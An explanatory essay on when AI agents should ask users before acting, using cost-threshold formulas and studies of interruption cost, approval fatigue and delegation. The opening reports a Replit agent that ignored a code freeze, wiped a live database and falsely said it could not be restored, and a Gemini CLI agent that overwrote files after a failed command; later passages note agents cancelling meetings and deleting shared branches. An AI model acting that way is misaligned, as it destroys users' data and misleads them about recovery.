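In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he could not restore the data, although he was able to.

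The agent disregarded Lemkin's clear instruction to ask first. It later wrote that it had panicked, which is weak evidence of the cause. Lemkin had already decided that it should ask, so it had no reason to weigh its confidence against the trouble of asking. Its false statement about recovery, by contrast, was a case of misplaced confidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

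In the same month, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. By Gupta's account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file overwrote the one before.

Gupta's request was clear, so the agent's mistake was misplaced confidence, not a missed ambiguity. In the formula, m was close to 1 and the agent overestimated s. Asking Gupta what he meant would not have helped. The agent could have found the problem by checking that the folder existed, which would have taken none of Gupta's time.

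## What a question costs the user, and what happens when the agent gets it wrong

An agent can check whether a folder exists without bothering anyone, but a question always takes some of the user's time. Suppose the agent asks which Thursday Bob meant. The user spends 10 seconds reading the question and 20 seconds deciding, then another 90 seconds getting back into the report they were writing. The cost of the question, K, is 2 minutes, but the agent observes only the 30 seconds between its question and the answer.

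| Part of the cost | What an agent could observe | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Time until the answer arrives | Whether the user was reading or away from the desk |
| Deciding | The same response time | How much of it went on the choice and how much on the wording |
| Lost concentration | Time until the user returns to the earlier document | Work away from the computer, and slower work after the return |
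| Annoyance | Ratings, dismissed questions, questions switched off | Users who are annoyed but carry on |

Any delay to the task is also part of K, and can be the largest part when the user is away.

### Estimating the cost of an interruption

Horvitz and colleagues built the attention model in their notification system by hand. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, learned such a model from recordings of people at work. They filmed each person over the shoulder while software logged computer activity, calendar entries, sound in the room and where the person was looking. The person then watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. For each level, the person stated how many dollars they would pay to avoid a particular interruption, such as a phone call or an on-screen alert.

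The model uses the logged evidence E to estimate the probability of each state S, and weights the stated costs accordingly:

expected cost of interruption = Σ p(S | E) · C(D, S)

Here C(D, S) is what the user would pay to avoid interruption D in state S. For example, suppose a user would pay one dollar to avoid an alert when busy and nothing when free, and the model estimates a 60% chance that the user is busy. The expected cost is 60 cents, or 1.2 minutes if the user values their time at $30 an hour. Adding 30 seconds for reading and answering makes K 1.7 minutes, so the action threshold for a 20-minute mistake is 0.915.

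Willingness to pay can reflect annoyance as well as lost time, while timing users measures only the lost time. But the payments are hypothetical, so the accuracy of the figures depends on how well people predict their own reactions.

Horvitz and Apacible tested the models on two people, with five hours of recordings from each. The table shows how often each model identified the right level.

| Information used | First person | Second person |
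|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common level) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Calendar only | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Computer activity only | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Computer activity and calendar | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| All of these, with camera and microphone | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All, but trained on the other person | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| All, trained on three people including this one | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Computer activity was the most useful source, and the camera and microphone added little. A model trained on one person did worse than a constant guess when tested on the other, so an agent can't simply apply what it has learned about one user's habits to another user.

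Even the better figures are probably too high. Horvitz and Apacible cut the recordings into two-second slices and picked the test slices at random. The first person's level changed only 202 times in more than 9,000 slices, so most test slices had nearly identical neighbours in the training data. A recording from a different day would have been a harder test.

In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible (2004) replaced the filming with a small window that popped up at intervals and asked whether the user was busy. If the user was active but didn't answer within a minute, the program counted that as busy. After several weeks, the models for two users, with 2,365 and 1,449 labelled cases, were right 87% and 85% of the time. The models for two others, with 789 and 470 cases, were right 70% and 71% of the time. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often each user was busy, since always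 guessing "busy" would be right 85% of the time for someone who is busy 85% of the time. The users also found the pop-ups somewhat annoying, so the measurement added to the burden of interruptions.

### Questions from a robot

Annoyance can matter even when a question has no visible effect on the user's work. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 students walked to one of several stations while remembering ten words. At the station, they had to write the words down with a pen of a particular colour, which a robot brought. In 450 trials, the robot asked the student about their destination on the way. Each student also did one trial without a question.

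The students recalled 75.3% of the words when the robot didn't ask a question. When it did, they recalled between 74.9% and 75.8%, depending on the robot's distance and the timing and wording of the question. But they rated the robot as significantly less helpful when it asked, regardless of distance, timing or wording. They found it significantly more distracting when it asked from 5 metres away, or when it asked "What station are you going to?" instead of a yes-or-no question. Many of these differences were less than one point on a five-point scale.

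The trial without a question always came first, which may explain part of the difference. An operator also made sure that the robot brought the right pen whatever the student answered, so no question prevented a mistake. Students might have rated the robot higher if its question had saved them a second walk.

The question and answer took about 5 seconds. If asking had no other downside, and a mistake took 20 minutes to repair, an agent should ask unless it was more than 99.6% confident. The ratings suggest that users would object to so many questions, but we can't convert ratings into minutes, so we can't use them to set K.

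### Assuming too low or too high a cost

An agent that relies on response times would estimate that the question about Bob takes half a minute of the user's time. If a mistake takes 20 minutes, the agent's threshold is 1 − 0.5/20 = 0.975, when the right threshold is 0.9. The agent therefore asks needlessly whenever its true chance of being right is between 0.9 and 0.975.

Another agent might assume that every question interrupts deep concentration and takes 5 minutes of the user's time. Its threshold for acting without asking is then 0.75, so it doesn't ask when its chance of being right is between 0.75 and 0.9, even though asking would save the user time on average. At 0.8, asking would save an average of 2 minutes.

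| True K = 2, L = 20 | Agent assumes K = 0.5 | Agent assumes K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold (should be 0.9) | 0.975 | 0.75 |
| Wrong decisions | Needless questions | Silent actions |
| Largest regret per request | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Regret on 100 requests, with chances spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 11 minutes | 45 minutes |

The low estimate is wrong by a factor of 4 and the high one by 2.5, but the high one does four times as much harm. The harm from a low estimate is also limited. An agent that estimated that questions took none of the user's time would always ask, wasting 20 minutes over these 100 requests, while one that estimated they took 10 minutes each would never ask and would lose 320 minutes.

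This comparison depends on how often the agent is right. For a very capable agent, the probability of being right might fall between 0.9 and 0.975 on most requests, where only the low estimate of K leads to wrong decisions. As agents improve, needless questions will therefore cause a larger share of the harm from a wrong K.

### One average cost for everyone

Suppose that half of an agent's users have a K of 0.5 minutes and the other half have a K of 8. If the agent uses the average, 4.25, its confidence threshold for acting is 0.79. At a confidence of 0.9, it acts for everyone, with an expected loss of 2 minutes each. This suits the second group, but the first group would rather spend half a minute on a question. At a confidence of 0.75, the agent asks everyone, although the second group would rather accept an expected loss of 5 minutes than an 8-minute interruption.

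The right thresholds are 0.975 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, so when the agent's confidence is between them, it always makes the wrong decision for one group.

| Minutes lost on 100 requests, with chances spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | User with K = 0.5 | User with K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the user's own K | 49 | 480 |
| Agent uses the average of 4.25 | 119 | 550 |

Each user loses 70 minutes because the agent uses the average, which more than doubles the total for the user who doesn't mind questions. A more accurate average wouldn't help, because 4.25 is already the best single figure for an agent that can't tell its users apart.

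The two costs could also apply to one person who is free half the time and busy the other half. A model like BusyBody would then help, but only an accurate one would help much. If it recognised each state 70% of the time, the loss from not knowing K would fall from 70 minutes to 59, and at 87% it would fall to 32.

Users seem to differ in how they want to work with an agent. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each worked through 20 web tasks with an agent, and found four styles. Some people almost never stepped in, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some took frequent turns with the agent, and some made brief corrections and then handed control back.

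Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would step in. Users did so at about 15% of the steps, so a model that never predicts it is right 85.3% of the time. The best trained model was also right 85.3% of the time, though it found some of the moments when users stepped in. They built models of this kind, fitted to the different styles, into an agent that asked only when it expected the user to step in. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the original. The original asked for confirmation much more freely, so the improvement may come from fewer questions and not from better timing. Comparing the new agent with one that asked just as rarely, but at random moments, would show whether timing mattered.

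### How often to check a long task

In a long task, the agent can also ask the user to check its work so far. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. The participants typically looked at the final result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a formula for the best times to check.

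Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = t_check + P(no mistake) · T*(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) · [(m − i) · t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) · t_redo + T*(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. T*(j) is the expected time from step j onward if the remaining checks come at the best points. The formula assumes that one mistake spoils every later step. An algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing the best next check for each starting point.

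For example, suppose a task has 12 steps, a check takes 10 seconds, finding a mistake takes 3 seconds per step, and redoing work takes 10 seconds per step. If the agent makes a mistake at step 1 and the user checks only at the end, the agent spends 120 seconds redoing all 12 steps. If the user checks after every fourth step, the agent spends 40 seconds redoing four. The two extra checks take 20 seconds and save 80 seconds of redoing. If the mistake is at step 12, they still take 20 seconds but save only 24 seconds of searching.

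Zhou and colleagues tested this with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because the user had fewer steps to consider.

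However, every task in this comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed for each step, about a third of tasks would contain no mistakes, and extra checks on those tasks only take time. Waiting for the agent also made up 78% of the total. A user who did other work while waiting would gain less from a shorter wait and would have to interrupt that work for every check. The model includes neither effect, so its schedule probably has too many checks for such a user.

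The best schedule of checks depends heavily on the agent's success rate. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model's best schedule was to check nearly every step if the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less, and only once, at the end, if it got each step right 99% of the time. An overconfident agent would therefore schedule too few checks. Asking users how often they want to check may not correct this. Participants in the experiment expected the shopping task to be easy and wanted few checks on it, although agents often failed at it.

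### How often Claude asks, and how users respond

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in everyday use, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to request missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval for an action (11%). Stopping for missing credentials is rarely unnecessary, because the agent can't continue without them. Stopping to offer a choice between approaches is less clearly needed, since the user may not care which one the agent picks.

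Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary, but the data can't show how many without a record of how often users picked the option Claude would have chosen anyway.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude provide some evidence of the opposite error. In 32% of cases, the user stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction, and a question from Claude might have prevented some of these interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

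| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude can act without any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt Claude more, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each action to watching for problems. In terms of the ask-or-act rule, these users avoid K on each approval they skip and rely on catching mistakes early enough to keep L small. But the comparison is between people with different amounts of experience, and those who disliked the product may have left before they gained much. It also covers mostly software work, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and reverse.

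### When approval becomes a habit

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. The figure rose to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

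Approval requests can be useful even when users approve 97% of them. If users read every request carefully, 3% of the actions were unwanted, and a request saves time overall if a mistake would take more than 33 times as long to repair as the request takes to answer. A 5-second request therefore saves time if a mistake would take 3 minutes or more to repair. The case for asking about plans is much stronger, because presenting a plan saves time if a wrong one would waste more than about 2.6 times as long as the user needs to read it.

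But many users probably don't read the requests carefully. Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

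The ask-or-act rule has so far assumed that a question always leads to the right action. If the user catches only a share c of wrong actions, a request is worth c(1 − p)L, and the agent should act alone when

p > 1 − K/(cL)

This assumes that users never reject a correct action. The table applies the formula to a 5-second request, a 20-minute mistake and an agent that is 95% sure.

| Share of wrong actions the user catches | Value of the request | Action threshold |
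|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 seconds | 0.996 |
| 17% | 10 seconds | 0.975 |
| 5% | 3 seconds | 0.917 |

After 50 requests, the next one takes more time than it saves, even though the agent is no more reliable than before. An agent that asks too often because it underestimates K therefore also comes to overestimate the value of the answers. If it estimates K from response times, it will then lower its estimate further and ask even more often, because a habitual click takes less time than a considered answer.

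Approvals can also distort the agent's confidence. Suppose 10% of its actions are wrong and the user catches 17% of those. The user approves the other 98.3% of actions, so an agent that learns from approvals will estimate its accuracy at 98.3% instead of 90%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that an agent shouldn't treat it as a preference for future cases.

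The drop from 17% to 5% comes from a company with a product to promote, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. The software developer Simon Willison wrote about the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. The habit is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 that found people accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar, and few paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app.

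Fewer requests don't necessarily make users more careful, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote rules in advance about which actions an agent should ask about. They saw fewer requests for actions beyond the task than people using the other designs, but approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions the agent carried out, users had approved 133 when asked. The rules also determined which requests users saw, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking less often.

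Some users who get too many questions switch them off. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without approval. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. An agent that asks too often can therefore end up acting without asking, even when its confidence is low.

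### The case for frequent questions

The strongest reason to keep asking is that some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose a wrong command would delete a database that takes 40 hours to rebuild, and a question takes 2 minutes. With an attentive user, the agent should act without asking only if it is more than 99.92% sure the command is right. If the user catches only 5% of wrong commands, the threshold is still 98.3%, so an agent that is 95% sure should ask in either case. To act alone with an attentive user, the agent would have to distinguish a 99.95% chance of success from a 99.5% one, and language models' estimates are nowhere near that precise. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks on high-stakes actions, whatever the estimated accuracy.

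Such a rule doesn't have to lead to many questions. Anthropic classified nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Asking about all of these would mean 8 questions per 1,000 actions, which should be few enough for users to give each one their attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument using a model in which human attention is limited. In that model, a reviewer who gets five requests reads them all, while one who gets 300 approves a malicious action near the end. The result does not come from a study of real reviewers, but it is consistent with Anthropic's test.

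A developer could also make the most important questions slower to answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends "strategic friction" to keep users engaged, along with monitoring that flags careless approvals. This friction raises K in order to raise c. In the example with a 20-minute mistake and an agent that is 95% sure, suppose the user has to type the name of the file before the agent deletes it. If this takes 30 seconds instead of 5 but raises the share of mistakes caught from 5% to 80%, the expected time saved rises from 3 seconds to 48. The question is then worth asking, because it saves more time than it takes. For a harmless action, the longer question would waste the user's time.

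Anthropic chose instead to let low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead and to have a second model review the rest. In the test with the dangerous commands, this model blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewing model missed 17%. It is meant to stop cases such as one where a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" and Claude deletes shared copies of the code as well as local ones. Anthropic concedes that the change is arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

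An agent that asks only about irreversible actions must also be able to recognise them. A request to run a setup script can look routine even though the script could do almost anything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. If the agent can't tell which actions are irreversible, it has to ask about more of them, which takes more of the user's attention.

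## Users who answer late, never or wrongly

Delay has so far been a small part of K, which is reasonable when the user is at their desk. If the user is on a long flight, the question about Bob's lunch stays unanswered until they land. By then the restaurant may be full, or Bob may have made other plans.

### Adding the wait to K

If w is what each hour of delay costs the user, then

K = interruption + w · expected wait

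Suppose the interruption takes 2 minutes, the user will probably reply in 6 hours, and each hour of delay is as bad for them as losing one minute. Then K is 2 + 6 = 8 minutes. For a mistake that takes 20 minutes to repair, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. An agent that is 75% sure of the date should ask a user who is at their desk, but book the lunch without asking if the user is on a plane.

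The table shows what happens when the agent is wrong about where the user is. The totals are for 100 requests with calibrated confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.

| | User takes six hours, agent assumes an instant answer | User is at the desk, agent assumes six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold the agent uses | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Right threshold | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Wrong decisions | Needless questions | Silent actions |
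| Regret at a confidence of 0.75 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total loss with the right threshold | 480 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Total regret | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |

The regrets are equal because they depend only on L and the gap between the two thresholds. But the error doubles the total loss when the user is at the desk and adds only 38% when the user is away. Mistaking a present user for an absent one is also the easier error to avoid, since recent typing is good evidence that someone is there.

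### Asking with a time limit

The average wait can be misleading. Suppose the user replies at once half the time and after 12 hours the other half. The average is still six hours, so the simple rule gives the same threshold of 0.6. But the agent can also ask, wait an hour, and, if no reply has come, withdraw the question and act on its best guess.

At a confidence of 0.8, acting immediately loses an expected 4 minutes, and asking and waiting without a limit loses 8. With the one-hour limit, the user answers half the time, which takes 2 minutes. Otherwise, the user loses 1 minute to the delay and an expected 4 to the agent's guess. The average is 3.5 minutes, so asking with a limit is the best of the three. With this option, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.85.

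A time limit can also do harm, because when it runs out, the agent has to do something it was too unsure to do before.

### Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a team of personal assistant agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. About ten members of a research group used them around the clock from June to December 2000. Each user had an agent called Friday, which tracked the user's location, partly through a handheld computer with GPS. If the user was going to be late for a meeting, Friday could postpone it and tell the other agents. It could also volunteer the user for a presentation or order lunch.

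The first version learned from its user's past choices. One decision tree, a kind of flowchart that a program builds from examples, chose the action, and another chose whether to ask first. When Friday asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sat in the meeting room wasting their time. The researchers therefore gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday acted alone. This worked better at first, but continuous use led to some dramatic failures:

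- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when he did not reply in time.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give, also after a time-out.

In the two time-out cases, Friday learned almost nothing from five minutes of silence about what its user wanted. If it was too unsure to cancel the meeting before it asked, it was still too unsure afterwards. The harm from waiting had grown, which was a reason to act, but a short postponement would have been much safer than a cancellation. The 50 delays had a different cause. Each was reasonable by itself, but the agent never considered how much nuisance they caused in total.

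The project set out to study coordination among agents. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on the project, lists adjustable autonomy among the research problems nobody had anticipated. Agents with adjustable autonomy change how much they decide by themselves.

### Passing control back and forth

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single time-out with plans that let the agent hand a decision to the user and take it back several times. For example, the agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no answer, ask again, and decide alone if there is still no answer. To compare plans, they needed to know how good the user's and the agent's decisions would be, how soon the user was likely to reply, how quickly the harm from waiting would grow, and how much a postponement would help and harm.

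For a plan that asks and then decides alone at time T, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_user − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) · [Q_agent − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_user and Q_agent are the expected quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The agent should take the decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds Q_user − Q_agent, the advantage of having the user decide.

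A time limit on waiting for the user's reply is often pointless. If the user is equally likely to reply in any hour, however long the agent has waited, and each hour of delay does the same harm, then the agent's situation never changes, so if it was right to ask, it is right to keep waiting. A limit helps when silence makes a prompt reply less likely, as with a user who answers either at once or after 12 hours. It also helps when delay becomes more harmful, as when colleagues are gathering in a meeting room.

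Users took an average of five minutes to reply at their workstations and an hour on a handheld. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. Scerri and colleagues used reply times like these to calculate the expected utility of several plans.

| Meeting and user's location | Agent decides at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides |
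|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user away from the department | 14.6 | −200,000 trillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The figures for waiting indefinitely are absurd because the penalty for waiting is assumed to grow exponentially, so only the ranking of the plans is informative. Asking first is much better than deciding at once in the first three rows. In the last row, the user is so unlikely to reply in time that asking gains nothing, and postponing a large meeting makes the outcome worse.

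The new version of Friday chose its plan with a Markov decision process, a method that finds the best action in each situation by considering what is likely to follow. The model covered 2,800 situations for each meeting. The costs in the model kept Friday from postponing the same meeting a fourth time, and users could add their own prohibitions, such as one against moving a meeting to lunchtime.

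None of the four failures recurred after the change, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months. Most of the remaining mistakes were questions the agents asked a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging, but the users included the people who built the system, and nobody tested a simpler remedy, such as forbidding Friday to cancel anything without permission. Some users also adapted to their agents, arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

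The planning method was unnecessary where conditions hardly varied. The researchers replaced it with three lines of code for deciding when to close the bidding for a presentation slot. The code asked the human team leader and then decided alone. On records of past auctions, both versions closed the bidding at about the same time.

Scerri et al. also varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. As it rose, Friday asked in more situations, then in fewer. When the penalty is low, a wrong decision does little harm, so Friday doesn't need to ask. When it is very high, waiting for a slow reply does too much harm. Higher stakes therefore don't always justify more questions, because what raises L may also raise K. Small changes around the setting the group used made little difference to the plan.

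### Learning whether people will answer

The designers of Electric Elves estimated reply times in advance. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) had a simulated robot learn about its helpers as it worked. The robot can lose track of its position in a building and ask people in their offices where it is. It estimates each person's availability (how often they reply) and accuracy (how often a reply is right), while the cost of asking each person is set in advance. It uses these figures to choose a route, since a longer route may pass someone more helpful.

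An unanswered question costs nothing in this model, on the assumption that it didn't bother anyone. That assumption matters more than it may seem. Let α be the user's availability and u the cost of an unanswered question. If answers are always right and the agent acts on its own guess when none comes, it should ask when

α · [(1 − p)L − K] > (1 − α) · u

If u is zero, α cancels out, and the agent should ask the question even if the user hardly ever replies. But an unanswered question can delay the task or distract a user who sees it and ignores it. In the lunch example, at a confidence of 0.85, an answer takes 2 minutes and saves an expected 3 minutes of repairs, a net gain of 1 minute. If an unanswered question wastes 1 minute, the agent should ask a user who replies 70% of the time, but not one who replies 40% of the time.

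In one of Rosenthal and colleagues' simulations, a robot started out believing that neither of its two helpers would ever answer. It eventually learned to estimate their availability at 67% and 41%, because it sometimes tried a random action instead of following its current plan. A robot that always followed its plan learned very slowly, because it expected no answers and so didn't plan to ask.

By contrast, an agent that expects an answer every time will correct its mistake, because it will ask and soon notice when users don't reply. A new agent should therefore start by overestimating availability, provided its first questions are about matters that can wait. The simulation ran for 5,000 rounds, far more questions than any user would tolerate, but about 80 questions are enough to estimate a 70% reply rate to within 10 percentage points, if the rate is stable.

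Accuracy is harder to learn, because the robot can only check each answer against its own belief about where it is. An overconfident agent that used this method would rate users as less accurate each time they rightly corrected it, and would then ask them less often.

### Several agents and one user

A person may now run several agents at once, so a question from one delays the answer to another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

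In each period of their model, an agent can either search existing records for the missing information or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. It can also submit a question, which joins a queue. The person is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question. An agent can keep searching while its question waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

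Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. Let h be the initial probability that it is there, and f the chance that one search finds it if so. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = h · f · (1 − f)^k / (1 − h + h · (1 − f)^k)

Suppose the agent has no other work left, its question is in the queue and the person is away. Another search is then worthwhile if

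q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

Here c is the cost of a search, η is the person's cost of answering, and w is the cost of a period's delay. The person will be available after an average of 1/a periods, so the bracket is the saving from a successful search. With h = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the chance of success falls from 30% for the first search to 4.3% for the fifth and 2.2% for the sixth. If η and w are both 1 and a is 0.5, a successful search saves 3. At a cost of 0.1 per search, the agent should search five times and then wait. If the person were available only a quarter of the time (a = 0.25), a successful search would save 5, and a sixth search would be worthwhile.

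The best time to submit the question depends on how much of a burden the notification itself is to the person. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if that burden is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

An agent can be right to ask sooner if it has other work to do while it waits. With nothing else to do, it should try a promising search first, because asking would leave it idle until the answer came, but if it still has to add up suppliers' prices, it can ask immediately and do that in the meantime. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a single unit of such work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, although the agent makes the best choice in both cases. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor guide to whether it asks too many.

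Finding the best plan for many agents takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation. It solves the problem exactly for each task and each pair of tasks, then adds up how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its plans were on average 0.07% worse than the optimum. A version that ignored the competition for the person's attention was 1.24% worse, and a policy of always asking was 30.9% worse. Taking the competition into account helped more with more agents, improving the plans by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

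These results assume correct inputs. Wang and colleagues also tested both versions with one wrong input at a time, on 144 sets of four tasks. The table shows how far the cost exceeded the optimum.

| Input | Full policy, mean | Full policy, worst | Ignoring competition, mean | Ignoring competition, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.10% | 1.76% | 1.51% | 14.19% |
| Chance that records hold the answer, halved | 0.64% | 5.79% | 4.02% | 33.04% |
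| The same chance, 1.5 times too high | 0.67% | 9.29% | 0.99% | 12.82% |
| Chance that a search finds it, a quarter too low | 0.70% | 5.57% | 2.44% | 19.08% |
| Availability 0.2 too low | 0.74% | 10.26% | 0.53% | 5.79% |
| Availability 0.2 too high | 0.17% | 1.76% | 2.27% | 18.33% |

On average, the full policy loses very little from these errors, but in one set of tasks, underestimating availability raised its cost to 10.26% above the optimum. The cruder version does better with this underestimate than with the correct value, probably because two errors again cancel. Agents that ignore each other ask too often, and believing the person is seldom there makes them search more.

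In a third of the sets the person was always available, so there was nothing to overestimate. That may be part of why overestimating availability looks almost harmless. But even if the policy had been perfect in all of those sets, the average for the others would be only about 0.26%, so underestimating is still the worse error here.

The losses are small partly because the model's agents never act on a guess, and every answer and every successful search is correct. A wrong input can therefore waste time and effort, but it can't lead to a wrong booking or a deleted file. The model covers when an agent that needs an answer should ask, but not whether it should act without one. It also treats availability as independent from one period to the next, whereas people tend to answer several questions in one sitting and then leave.

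A test with real language models has the same gap. Agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol chose suppliers for simulated purchases and carried out every step correctly, so the test could not show how mistakes would affect the result. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the full policy cost an average of 11.2% less than the version that ignored competition. This figure comes from only ten sets of tasks and varied widely between them.

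### Wrong answers

Users sometimes misread a question, misremember a date or reply "yes" when the agent has asked which of two days they mean. Let r be the probability that the user's answer is right, and suppose that the agent follows the answer whatever it is. Acting loses an expected (1 − p)L, as before, but asking now costs K + (1 − r)L. Acting is better when

p > r − K/L

With r = 1, this is the basic threshold. Each percentage point of unreliability lowers the threshold by one point.

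| Reliability of the answer, r | Threshold for a user at the desk (K = 2) | Threshold for a user who takes six hours (K = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Suppose an agent is 85% sure which Thursday Bob meant, and the user, who has only glanced at Bob's email, is right 80% of the time. Asking takes 2 minutes and choosing the wrong date loses 20, so acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.15 × 20 = 3 minutes. An agent that assumes the user is always right will ask, expecting to lose only 2 minutes, but the true expected loss is 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 minutes. A wrong answer can make the agent abandon a correct guess, whereas a user who approves actions out of habit lets wrong ones through but leaves right ones unchanged.

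Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a formal version of this rule for agents that remember a user's preferences. If such an agent reads that the user now wants short summaries with no code, the user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a document. The agent can accept the change, reject it or ask. Let e be the probability of error if it decides without asking, κ the cost of a question as a fraction of the cost of an error, and ε the probability that the answer is wrong. The best policy is to ask exactly when

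e > κ + ε

Substituting e = 1 − p, κ = K/L and ε = 1 − r gives the same threshold, p < r − K/L. The average loss is then the average of min(e, κ + ε), so the option to ask never increases it if the agent knows e, κ and ε. The proof assumes that wrongly accepting a change is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and that the user is equally likely to be wrong in either case.

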